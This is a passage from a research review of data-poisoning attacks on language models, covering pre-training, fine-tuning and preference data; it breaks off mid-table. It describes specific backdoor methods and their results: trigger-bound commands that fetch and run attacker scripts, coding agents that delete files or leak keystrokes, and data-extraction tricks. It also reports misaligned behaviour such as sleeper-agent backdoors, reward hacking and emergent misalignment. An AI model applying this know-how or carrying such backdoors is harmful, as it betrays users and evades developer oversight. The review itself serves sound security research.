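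A language model scored each fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how far the score had risen. Larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour and the political bias. For harmful requests, the score rose about 0.15 more in a model ten times larger, assuming the regression uses natural logarithms. Larger models also tended to pick up more of the code backdoor, but this trend could have been chance (p = 0.13). The code backdoor is the only one of the three that resembles Souly and colleagues' attacks.

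Gemma-2 was an exception, with larger versions less affected than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might explain this, or that the smallest Gemma-2 may just be unusually vulnerable. They also couldn't tell whether large models learn bad behaviour faster or lose their safety training more easily. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) found that attacks on models trained to reason step by step also succeeded more often on larger models.

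Two theoretical papers offer partial explanations of why so little poison is enough. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a very small model that can be solved exactly to find how strong a trigger must be (how far it must shift the input) when the attacker controls a share π of one class. If the model can only reweight fixed features, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the strength scales as π^(−1/4). When the share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the first case but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second. Learning a new feature thus makes dilution easier to overcome, but the result doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough at any scale, because a trigger of fixed strength would still need a fixed share of the class.

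Peinemann and colleagues proved that a single sample can be enough to poison linear models and simple neural networks, even if the attacker has never seen the training data. For a linear classifier, however, the proof requires a poisoned point whose distance from the origin grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The researchers found that much smaller points worked in experiments, but did not test whether an outlier filter would remove them.

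These results don't show what happens in the largest models. The 11-trillion-token corpus that NIST mentions is about 42 times larger than the biggest one Souly and colleagues used. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the pattern holds at larger sizes, or for behaviour that is harder to teach than gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that a backdoor for AI agents, planted at rates of 0.01% and below, fired on only 1.4% of prompts at most by the end of later training.

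### Attacks without a trigger

Clean data does little against a backdoor, probably because it doesn't show the model what should follow the trigger. If the trigger is a string that almost never occurs naturally, adding a million more clean documents doesn't change that. A larger corpus can counter a false claim about a vaccine, however, because it also contains more accurate pages about vaccines.

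*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) presents a toy model in which each training example carries information about just one of many features. When a feature has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can badly distort what the model learns about it. When every feature has plenty of clean examples, the poison's effect on each one shrinks to match the poisoned share of the data. A rare trigger resembles the first case and a well-covered topic the second, although Halder and colleagues do not make this comparison.

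The best-known test of a trigger-free attack uses medical falsehoods. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them out rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The effect was much smaller than that of a working backdoor, even though the poison rate was six times higher than in the 13-billion-parameter gibberish runs. But users can be misled without typing a trigger, and even a small increase in bad medical advice could hurt people.

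Alber and colleagues also built a check on the model's answers using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and about four in five of its alarms were correct. It doesn't depend on how a falsehood got into the model, so it should work equally well on ordinary errors, but only on subjects that have a reliable graph.

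The medical study does not show whether the number of falsehoods or their share of the training data matters more. Testing that would require planting the same number of falsehoods in corpora of different sizes. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a model a hidden fondness for a chosen subject, and 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The share mattered in that attack, so adding clean data did dilute the poison.

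For attacks that only aim to make a model worse, researchers again measure poison as a share of the training data. Halder and colleagues trained small language models with different amounts of random poison and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C* · ε^*a*, where ε is the poison rate. If *a* is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage, and if *a* is 2, it does a hundredth. Both *C* and *a* varied with model size and length of training, so the results don't give a single figure for the expected damage. They do suggest that campaigns like Poison Fountain can't rely on a few hundred pages, because general damage shrinks with the poison's share of the corpus.

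## Does poison from pre-training survive the training that follows?

Few people use a model straight from pre-training. Developers first train it to hold conversations, refuse harmful requests and use tools, with data that someone posting on the web usually can't tamper with. Souly and colleagues' pre-training backdoor faded only slowly under further clean training, but most of that training used the same kind of text as before. Later stages teach new behaviour, so they might remove poison faster.

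Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test from start to finish whether poison from pre-training survives later training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then applied clean SFT and DPO. The poisoned documents imitated conversations with a chatbot. An outside attacker wouldn't know the developer's chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's), so the researchers used the templates of five other models.

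The researchers planted four payloads, each in separate models, and called an attack persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. Even a small difference could meet that test, but the first payload had a large effect. Models trained to produce gibberish after a trigger did so on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and behaved normally without the trigger. The second payload made a model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. In all but the smallest model, it leaked more text than a hand-written extraction prompt did from an unpoisoned model.

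The third payload had no trigger and consisted of false or biased comparisons, such as that one printer brand is better than another or that California is larger than Texas. After SFT and DPO, the models still tended to favour the planted answers, although the test only checked which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability.

The fourth payload, harmful answers after a trigger, did not measurably persist, though the trigger still often made the output incoherent. Zhang and colleagues trained on only about 5% of the normal amount of data, and they suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The safety training may therefore be less effective against this payload than the result suggests.

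Because pre-training runs are expensive, the researchers tested lower poison rates only with the gibberish attack, which was their most potent. It clearly persisted at a rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens out of 100 billion.

The failure of the fourth payload seemed to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues had published earlier in 2024. They trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when they saw a trigger, and found that the backdoor survived reinforcement learning meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. In one set-up, the triggered vulnerabilities became slightly more common. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) that the increase could be noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable.

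The two results are compatible. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove a strong backdoor, but did not test whether poison scattered through a web corpus can create one that strong.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, tested a more dangerous payload. Its models were agents whose output runs as commands on the user's computer, and the planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one memorised command can carry out many different attacks.

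The researchers used the architecture of the open Qwen3 family to train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. The later training was clean. It consisted of SFT on about 144,000 examples, a little under half of them about command-line work and coding, then DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe responses, and finally RLVR on 200 command-line tasks.

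They compared two ways of writing the poison. The first demonstrates the behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues' documents did, with a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The second states as if it were a fact that the command belongs with the trigger, for example in a passing mention in a forum answer or a technical manual.

There were also two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which users on that company's computers would supply without knowing.

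The researchers drew 32 answers to each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger, and counted the attack on a prompt as successful if at least one answer contained the command. They reason that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one answer with the command, provided the agent's permissions let it run. The table gives the results for poison that states a rule, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the share of all answers that contained the command.

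| Trigger | Parameters | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | After RLVR, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
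| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Before SFT, a model has not yet learned to respond as an agent, so it rarely produces commands of any kind in this test. Once SFT taught the model to respond this way, the backdoor became visible. The low figures in the first column therefore don't show that the backdoor was weak before SFT, and they can't serve as a baseline for how much the later training removed.

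For the ordinary trigger in the largest model, the generous counting rule made less difference than it could have. The single-try rate was 50.9%, but a rate of only 8% could have produced the same headline figure.

With the rare trigger, 32 tries per prompt succeeded on 10.5% of prompts. If every prompt carried the same 1.8% risk per try, the figure would be 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%, so the successes must be concentrated on a small group of prompts. An attacker who retries one request will therefore usually fail, but trying 32 different requests would give roughly a 44% chance of at least one success.

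Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed. With the rare trigger, the three 4-billion-parameter models ended between 3.8% and 20.0%, and with the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The increase with size is clear in the averages, but the exact figures for the weaker attacks are not reliable.

Poison that demonstrated the behaviour hardly worked. In the 4-billion-parameter model it ended at 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of responding, which clean conversations overwrite, while a stated rule becomes knowledge that later training does not correct. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The two sets of documents also differed in variety, with 50 writing styles for the rules and 20 for the demonstrations.

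A developer would have been unlikely to notice the backdoor in ordinary tests. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on benchmarks, and after the later training, at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger contained the command.

### Half a million documents

In this study, a poison rate of 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens. In one of the weaker attacks, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the corpus, an average of about 200 tokens each. At that length, the full attack took roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models output gibberish.

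An attacker using comment sections would have to post about 12.6 million comments, or 500,000 / (0.719 × 0.055), even if moderators removed none. An attacker with their own websites might find it easier to produce that much text, as the Pravda network does, but much of it might never reach the corpus.

The researchers also tried less poison, using the rare trigger and a single run at each rate. With 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the corpus), the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% of single tries. Planting that much poison through comments would take about 63,000 comments. The effect is tiny but probably real, since the model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. Oddly, 50,000 documents did slightly worse, succeeding on 0.8% of prompts.

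The attack failed completely in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, including one with the ordinary trigger in a 4-billion-parameter model. At these model sizes, then, the finding that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish does not extend to a command that has to survive agent training.

Another run is harder to explain. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached a 20.8% success rate with the rare trigger. None of the three 1.7-billion-parameter models in the main experiment got above 9.4%, although their data contained ten times as many poisoned documents and a higher share of poison. The 4-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents reached only 0.8%. That also goes against the paper's claim that success always rises with model size, although the 4-billion-parameter model had a larger corpus. Chance differences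 between runs may explain much of the variation.

### A brand preference that faded

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the study behind the comment-section estimates, also trained models on poisoned data and found that larger models kept less of the poison. The poison was meant to make a model prefer one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, without a trigger. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison for each pair of companies consisted of 40 short texts, repeated until they made up the intended share of the data.

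After pre-training, the researchers ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean chat and safety examples, but no preference training or reinforcement learning. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unpoisoned model did so slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points a poisoning rate of 0.1% added to that figure.

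| Parameters | Shift before SFT | Shift after SFT | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The fading is even more striking because the larger models trained on more poison. The poison rate was fixed but the amount of training data grew with model size, so the largest model trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. In the agent experiment, by contrast, models of every size trained on the same amount of poison.

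But the trend is much weaker at lower poison rates. With 0.001% poison, the shift after SFT was between 1.5 and 4.2 points and showed no clear relation to model size. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times more poison raised the final shift only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. The test used only 20 held-out questions per pair of companies, so differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

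The results above come from poisoned texts laid out as a conversation, with labels marking the user and the assistant. Most website comments have no such labels. Without the labels, the texts worked just as well before SFT but had almost no effect afterwards in the two largest models.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Later training | What remained | Effect of model size |
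|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Yes | SFT, DPO | Up to 100% of triggered prompts | No clear pattern |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers | Yes | SFT, DPO | No measurable rise | No clear pattern |
| Zhang and colleagues | False or biased comparisons | No | SFT, DPO | A consistent bias | No clear pattern |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Malicious command | Yes | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Up to 92.7% over 32 tries | Larger models kept more |
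| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Brand preference | No | SFT | 0.9 to 7.4 points at 0.1% poison | Larger models kept less |

A backdoor can fade even when later training never includes its trigger, so the trigger's rarity in clean data doesn't fully explain why some poison survives. Zhan and colleagues started with coding agents in which fine-tuning had planted a backdoor that fired on 100% of triggered test inputs. Clean SFT cut this rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning then changed it by at most one percentage point. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO stopped a backdoor planted during SFT from firing. Poison can also persist without a trigger, as Zhang and colleagues' false comparisons did.

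*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* found that reinforcement learning on clean data can strengthen a backdoor that had almost stopped firing. The paper argues that this can happen whichever earlier stage the backdoor was planted in, although its own experiments planted it during supervised fine-tuning.

The kind of payload may matter more. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) as acceptable. They hoped this would keep the model from turning to other misconduct once it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model endorsed the new view even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Documents that taught the model a new link between reward hacking and particular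 ethical opinions did shape its later behaviour as intended.

Jose and Stastny conclude that planted documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. A link between a strange string and a command is new, while a claim about Renault has to outweigh everything else the model has learned about the brand. That would help explain why the command lasted and the brand preference didn't. It fits less well with Zhang and colleagues' results, because some of their false comparisons contradicted well-known facts and still left a bias.

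The two experiments may also disagree because they tested different model sizes. The brand experiment stopped at 1.3 billion parameters and the agent experiment started at 0.6 billion, so the ranges hardly overlap, and the trend could reverse somewhere around a billion. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the agent result. It found that larger models forgot less during instruction tuning, measured by the questions a model answered correctly before later training and wrongly afterwards, corrected for lucky guesses. But most of what its benchmarks test probably appears many times in pre-training data, and rare poison may not behave the same way.

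There is better evidence that the content of the later training matters. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied documents that developers add between pre-training and fine-tuning to shape a model's values. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

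Replacing 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%. The model could still recite the charter, and still said it preferred following rules to making a profit. A small amount of contrary training can therefore override a large amount of planted text without erasing what the model learned from it. In the agent experiment, nothing in the later data contradicted the link between trigger and command. The chat and safety examples in the brand experiment may have taught the models to compare products more evenly, but the study did not check this.

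The same experiments cast some doubt on the idea that stated rules last longer than demonstrations. Baines and colleagues found that the models they trained followed certain rules less when documents only described the rules than when documents showed models following them. However, their demonstrations were ordinary prose, while those in the agent experiment were conversations in an unfamiliar chat template. The template, rather than the use of demonstrations, may explain why the agent experiment's demonstrations lasted less well.

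Contrary examples can't explain every case of fading. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made about 1% of a 6.9-billion-parameter model's training data documents about AI systems that misbehave. This raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned action in test questions from 45% to 51%, but after SFT and DPO it chose that action less often than a model trained without the extra documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from 2025. The documents' effect tended to disappear after later training in maths, coding and reasoning, which included no safety examples. A broad tendency to misbehave may be easier to remove than a specific command tied to a specific trigger.

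Nobody has yet planted a triggered command and a brand preference in the same models and put both through the same later training. Without that comparison, the rise from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is weak evidence of what would happen in a commercial model many times larger.

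## How can fine-tuning data be poisoned?

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) report in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* that supervised fine-tuning datasets often contain only thousands of examples, and list some of the people who supply them. Contractors wrote the maths problems in the GSM8K dataset. LIMA includes questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, and WildChat consists of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot.

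An attacker who submits a finished conversation for fine-tuning writes both the prompt and the response. If the developer records chats with its own model, the attacker writes only the prompts and has to get the model to produce the desired response. Developers of AI agents also record a strong model working on live websites and train a smaller model on the recordings, so a web page that misleads the strong model can influence the smaller model too.

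Fine-tuning samples act more directly on behaviour than pre-training text does, because they show the model exactly what to answer.

### How a few samples bind a trigger to a response

SFT adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise the loss

L(θ) = −Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log *p*_θ(*y*_t | *x*, *y*_1, …, *y*_{t−1})

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the desired response and *y*_t is the response's *t*-th token. The loss usually covers only the response, so the model learns to answer the prompt but not to reproduce it. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kerkoporta* that when developers train on recordings of agents, they also leave tool outputs out of the loss. A trigger can therefore sit in a file the agent reads, and the model learns only what to do after reading it.

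The lower the probability a model assigns to a token in the training data, the more that token adds to the loss. A token with a probability of 80% adds about 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9. Malicious responses usually have a low probability at first, so each poisoned sample initially changes the weights more than an ordinary one does.

A simple model shows why clean samples don't cancel this out. Suppose the log-odds of the payload are *b* + *w*·*z*, where *z* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Each poisoned sample raises *w* in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the payload's current probability. Clean samples have *z* = 0, so they lower *b* but don't change *w*, however many there are. That fits the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found. But the poisoned samples need to be consistent. If half of the samples with the trigger had ordinary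 responses, *w* would settle where the payload was about 50% likely. Real networks don't store a trigger in a separate weight, and clean training can still disturb a backdoor.

### From phrases to topics

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions for many kinds of task. As few as 100 poisoned samples could make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative or produce useless output when the phrase appeared. The damage extended to hundreds of tasks that were not in the training data, and larger models were more vulnerable. An attacker who poisons a few tasks can therefore affect others too, such as summarising and translation.

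In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used a whole topic as the trigger. Whenever users raised the topic, the poisoned model behaved as if they had added a hidden instruction. In one test, the hidden instruction was to describe Joe Biden negatively. Fifty-two poisoned samples, 0.1% of the fine-tuning set, raised the share of negative answers to questions about Biden from 0% to 40%.

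Users supply such a trigger themselves. The samples can pass for ordinary opinionated answers, since they contain no odd strings that a reviewer might notice.

Backdoors don't always transfer as well as Wan and colleagues' did. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li, Liu and colleagues tested attacks that plant a backdoor in one language and trigger it in another. They found no transfer in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had reported nearly perfect transfer in larger models.

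### When narrow data changes a model broadly

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

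Insecure code alone does not explain the broad misalignment, because the same kind of code did not cause it when the users in the training examples asked for the code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that deceives its users.

This differs from a backdoor because the bad behaviour needs no trigger and spreads well beyond what the samples show. An attacker has less control over the result, and a developer who asks the model a range of ordinary questions has a fair chance of noticing it. But the two can be combined. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and those models showed the broader misalignment only when it was.

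In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of insecure code. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers traced the effect partly to an internal feature associated with toxic characters. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless samples largely reversed it, so this kind of damage, once noticed, is probably easier to repair than a hidden backdoor.

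An attacker who only wants a model to stop refusing harmful requests has an easier method. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites Shadow Alignment, in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to bypass a model's safety training. Those examples openly show the unwanted behaviour, so a reviewer has much more to notice than in subliminal learning, where a model picks up another model's traits from outputs on unrelated subjects.

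### Backdoors in coding agents

In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warned in November that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints could each make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which tests the checkpoint attack in detail. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and publishes it as a better coding model.

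Syros and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on recordings of a larger model solving about 2,400 coding tasks. In the poisoned recordings, a tool's output contains the trigger, and the agent's next step contains a malicious command and reasoning that mentions the trigger. One payload deleted the user's working files, another sent the attacker every command the user typed, and a third let the attacker connect to the computer. With the last two, the agent carries on with its task, so the user may see nothing wrong.

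Each poisoned recording had a clean counterpart with no trigger and a normal next step. The clean recordings were meant to keep the model from producing the payload after tool results that lacked the trigger. They seem to have worked, since the payload almost never appeared without it.

The researchers counted a trial as successful only if the command ran and had its intended effect. They tested the models on tasks like those in training and on five real software projects that the models had not trained on.

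| Poisoned recordings per 100 clean ones | Share of all training samples, including twins | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Up to 8% | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25 | 17% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50 | 25% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

The top row covers only the payload that leaks commands. The other rows give the range across both models and all three payloads.

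If all 2,400 tasks served as clean examples, the bottom row corresponds to about 1,200 poisoned samples. That is far more than Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5 switch language, but close to what Pallakonda and colleagues needed for an extra malicious command. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data matters, because both rose together.

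The backdoor also depended on the reasoning in the poisoned samples. When Syros and colleagues removed the passages that mention the trigger and payload, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. This dependence is a serious weakness for the attacker, because anyone who reads the samples or the agent's reasoning when the backdoor activates has a good chance of spotting it.

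Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding, so the researchers then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had fallen from 42.9% to 38.1%. It recovered to 40.9% after the extra training, while attack success rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model's score had fallen from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there after the extra training, although it recovered slightly if runs that hit the time limit are excluded.

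According to the paper, backdoored models can outperform clean ones, which would encourage people to download them. The smaller backdoored model scored 35.6% on a test of command-line tasks, against 31.0% for the clean model. But the clean model did not get the extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether a backdoored model would outperform a clean one with similar training.

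People may run a published model in different software from the one the attacker trained it for. The poisoned recordings came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the backdoor that leaks commands worked best there. It succeeded in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. In OpenAI's Codex, which gives the model different tools, those rates fell to 37% and 63%.

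These results are weaker evidence about attackers who can only supply data, because Syros and colleagues also chose which parts of each recording counted towards the loss. An attacker who adds samples to someone else's dataset would also struggle to supply a quarter of it. They could reach that share by publishing a complete dataset, but would then have to persuade developers to use it.

An attacker can poison fine-tuning data without any control over training by planting code in public repositories. The survey of agent security describes TrojanPuzzle, an attack that uses such code to make a model suggest vulnerable code for particular tasks.

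### The price of a poisoned model

Poisoning a model that someone else will download is cheap. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, did it in July 2026 in about an hour for less than $100. That seems plausible, since Syros and colleagues needed only one data-centre graphics chip for the fine-tuning stage of their attack. The cost does not include getting anyone to use the model, which is probably harder.

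*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a similar test. A researcher at the company backdoored five open-weight models with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The trigger was a request to edit a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. All of the models' outputs on those requests contained the payload, and the models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

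Whether a poisoned model seems to behave normally depends on what the tests measure. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares models that have simple fine-tuning backdoors with models fine-tuned on clean data. Their scores barely differed on three common reasoning benchmarks, but differed by −7.5 to +10 points on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. The poison had changed the models even when the trigger was absent. A developer without a clean copy for comparison might still struggle to detect a backdoor this way, because ordinary fine-tuning also shifts scores.

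### Making a model leak other people's data

Poison can also make a model reveal other people's contributions to its training data. Furukawa and Oprea's attack, from September 2026, targets a company that fine-tunes a model on questions collected from users. The attacker submits an ordinary question and answer, then a second exchange in which the user asks for a question on a certain topic and the assistant replies with that same question. From a few dozen such exchanges, the model learns to answer requests for a question by producing one from its training data. Once the company releases the model, the attacker asks it for questions on hundreds of topics and collects other users' questions.

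Some of the output will be invented, so the attacker needs a way to find the topics that yield real training data. Furukawa and Oprea use a second model that was not trained on the company's data. If that model predicts the questions on a topic poorly, those questions are more likely to come from the private data, and the attacker concentrates on that topic.

They tested the attack on public maths and coding datasets, used in place of private ones. Each fine-tuning set contained 5,040 honest records. The table shows the share of honest questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word.

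| Model and dataset | No poison | 50 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, OpenMathInstruct-2 | 2.38% | 8.84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 1.90% | 5.85% |

For the Qwen model, the number of exposed questions rose from roughly 120 to 445, with about 40,000 queries. Most of the data stayed private, but exposing even 120 questions would be a problem for a company that had promised its users confidentiality.

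The main experiments also computed the loss on both prompts and responses, which trained the models to reproduce users' questions. Many developers leave prompts out of the loss. The attack would probably recover less from their models, because they would be trained to produce only the answers, with the honest questions as context.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that extracts a particular secret, such as a Social Security number in an employee record. The attacker knows the layout of the record but not the number. They add decoy records with the same layout and random numbers, which are meant to make the model treat those numbers as unlikely. Meanwhile, ordinary training on the real record makes the real number more likely. The model can only fit both by memorising the real number as an exception, and the attacker later recovers it by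 prompting the model with the start of the record.

If the attacker controls the training code, they can reverse the sign of the loss on the decoys:

L_total = Σ_ordinary L − α · Σ_decoys L

The factor α sets how strongly training pushes the decoys away. In this version, the probability the model gave to the secret rose from 0.01–0.04 to 0.7–0.92.

An attacker who only supplies data can't reverse the sign of the loss, and training on plain decoys would make their numbers more likely, when the attack needs them to be less likely. Al Mamun and colleagues therefore put a specially chosen sequence of tokens before each decoy. Training on the decoy with this prefix changes the weights in nearly the same direction as the reversed loss would, which makes the number less likely when the prefix is absent. This version of the attack recovered 86% of secrets from language models and 83% from models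 that also process images.

Those rates are far higher than Furukawa and Oprea's, but the attacker has to know the exact layout of the record and choose the prefixes with a stand-in model of the same architecture as the victim's. The prefixes may also look strange to a reviewer, since a program picks them for their effect on the weights rather than their meaning. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker needs to know only the subject of the fine-tuning data, and submits text that looks like an ordinary request for a practice question.

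## What happens when human preference data are poisoned?

An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data can write the response the model will imitate. In preference training, the attacker usually only chooses which of two model-written responses to mark as better. This gives the attacker less control, but it is also harder for a reviewer to notice. Honest annotators often disagree about which response is better, so a dishonest label looks like ordinary disagreement.

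### From marks to behaviour

A preference pair consists of a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*_w and a rejected response *y*_l. In RLHF, a reward model learns from these pairs to give any response a score r(*x*, *y*). The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of an annotator preferring *y*_w depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(*y*_w preferred) = σ(r(*x*, *y*_w) − r(*x*, *y*_l)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

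The function σ turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the reward model means minimising the average over all pairs of

L_reward = −log σ(r(*x*, *y*_w) − r(*x*, *y*_l))

The language model π then writes responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts π to maximise

E[r(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

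E is the average over prompts and the model's own responses, and π_ref is the model before this stage. KL measures how much the two models' responses differ, and β sets the penalty for that difference.

DPO trains on the pairs directly, by minimising the average of

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)])

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to response *y* after prompt *x*. Each term with a β replaces a reward, and is positive if training has made that response more likely. Otherwise the loss is the same as the reward model's.

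### One reversed label

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the better of two responses 2 points higher, which gives that response a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.881 of being preferred. In this table, "pull" is the size of the gradient, meaning how strongly training on the pair pushes the gap between the two scores to change.

| | Correct label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|
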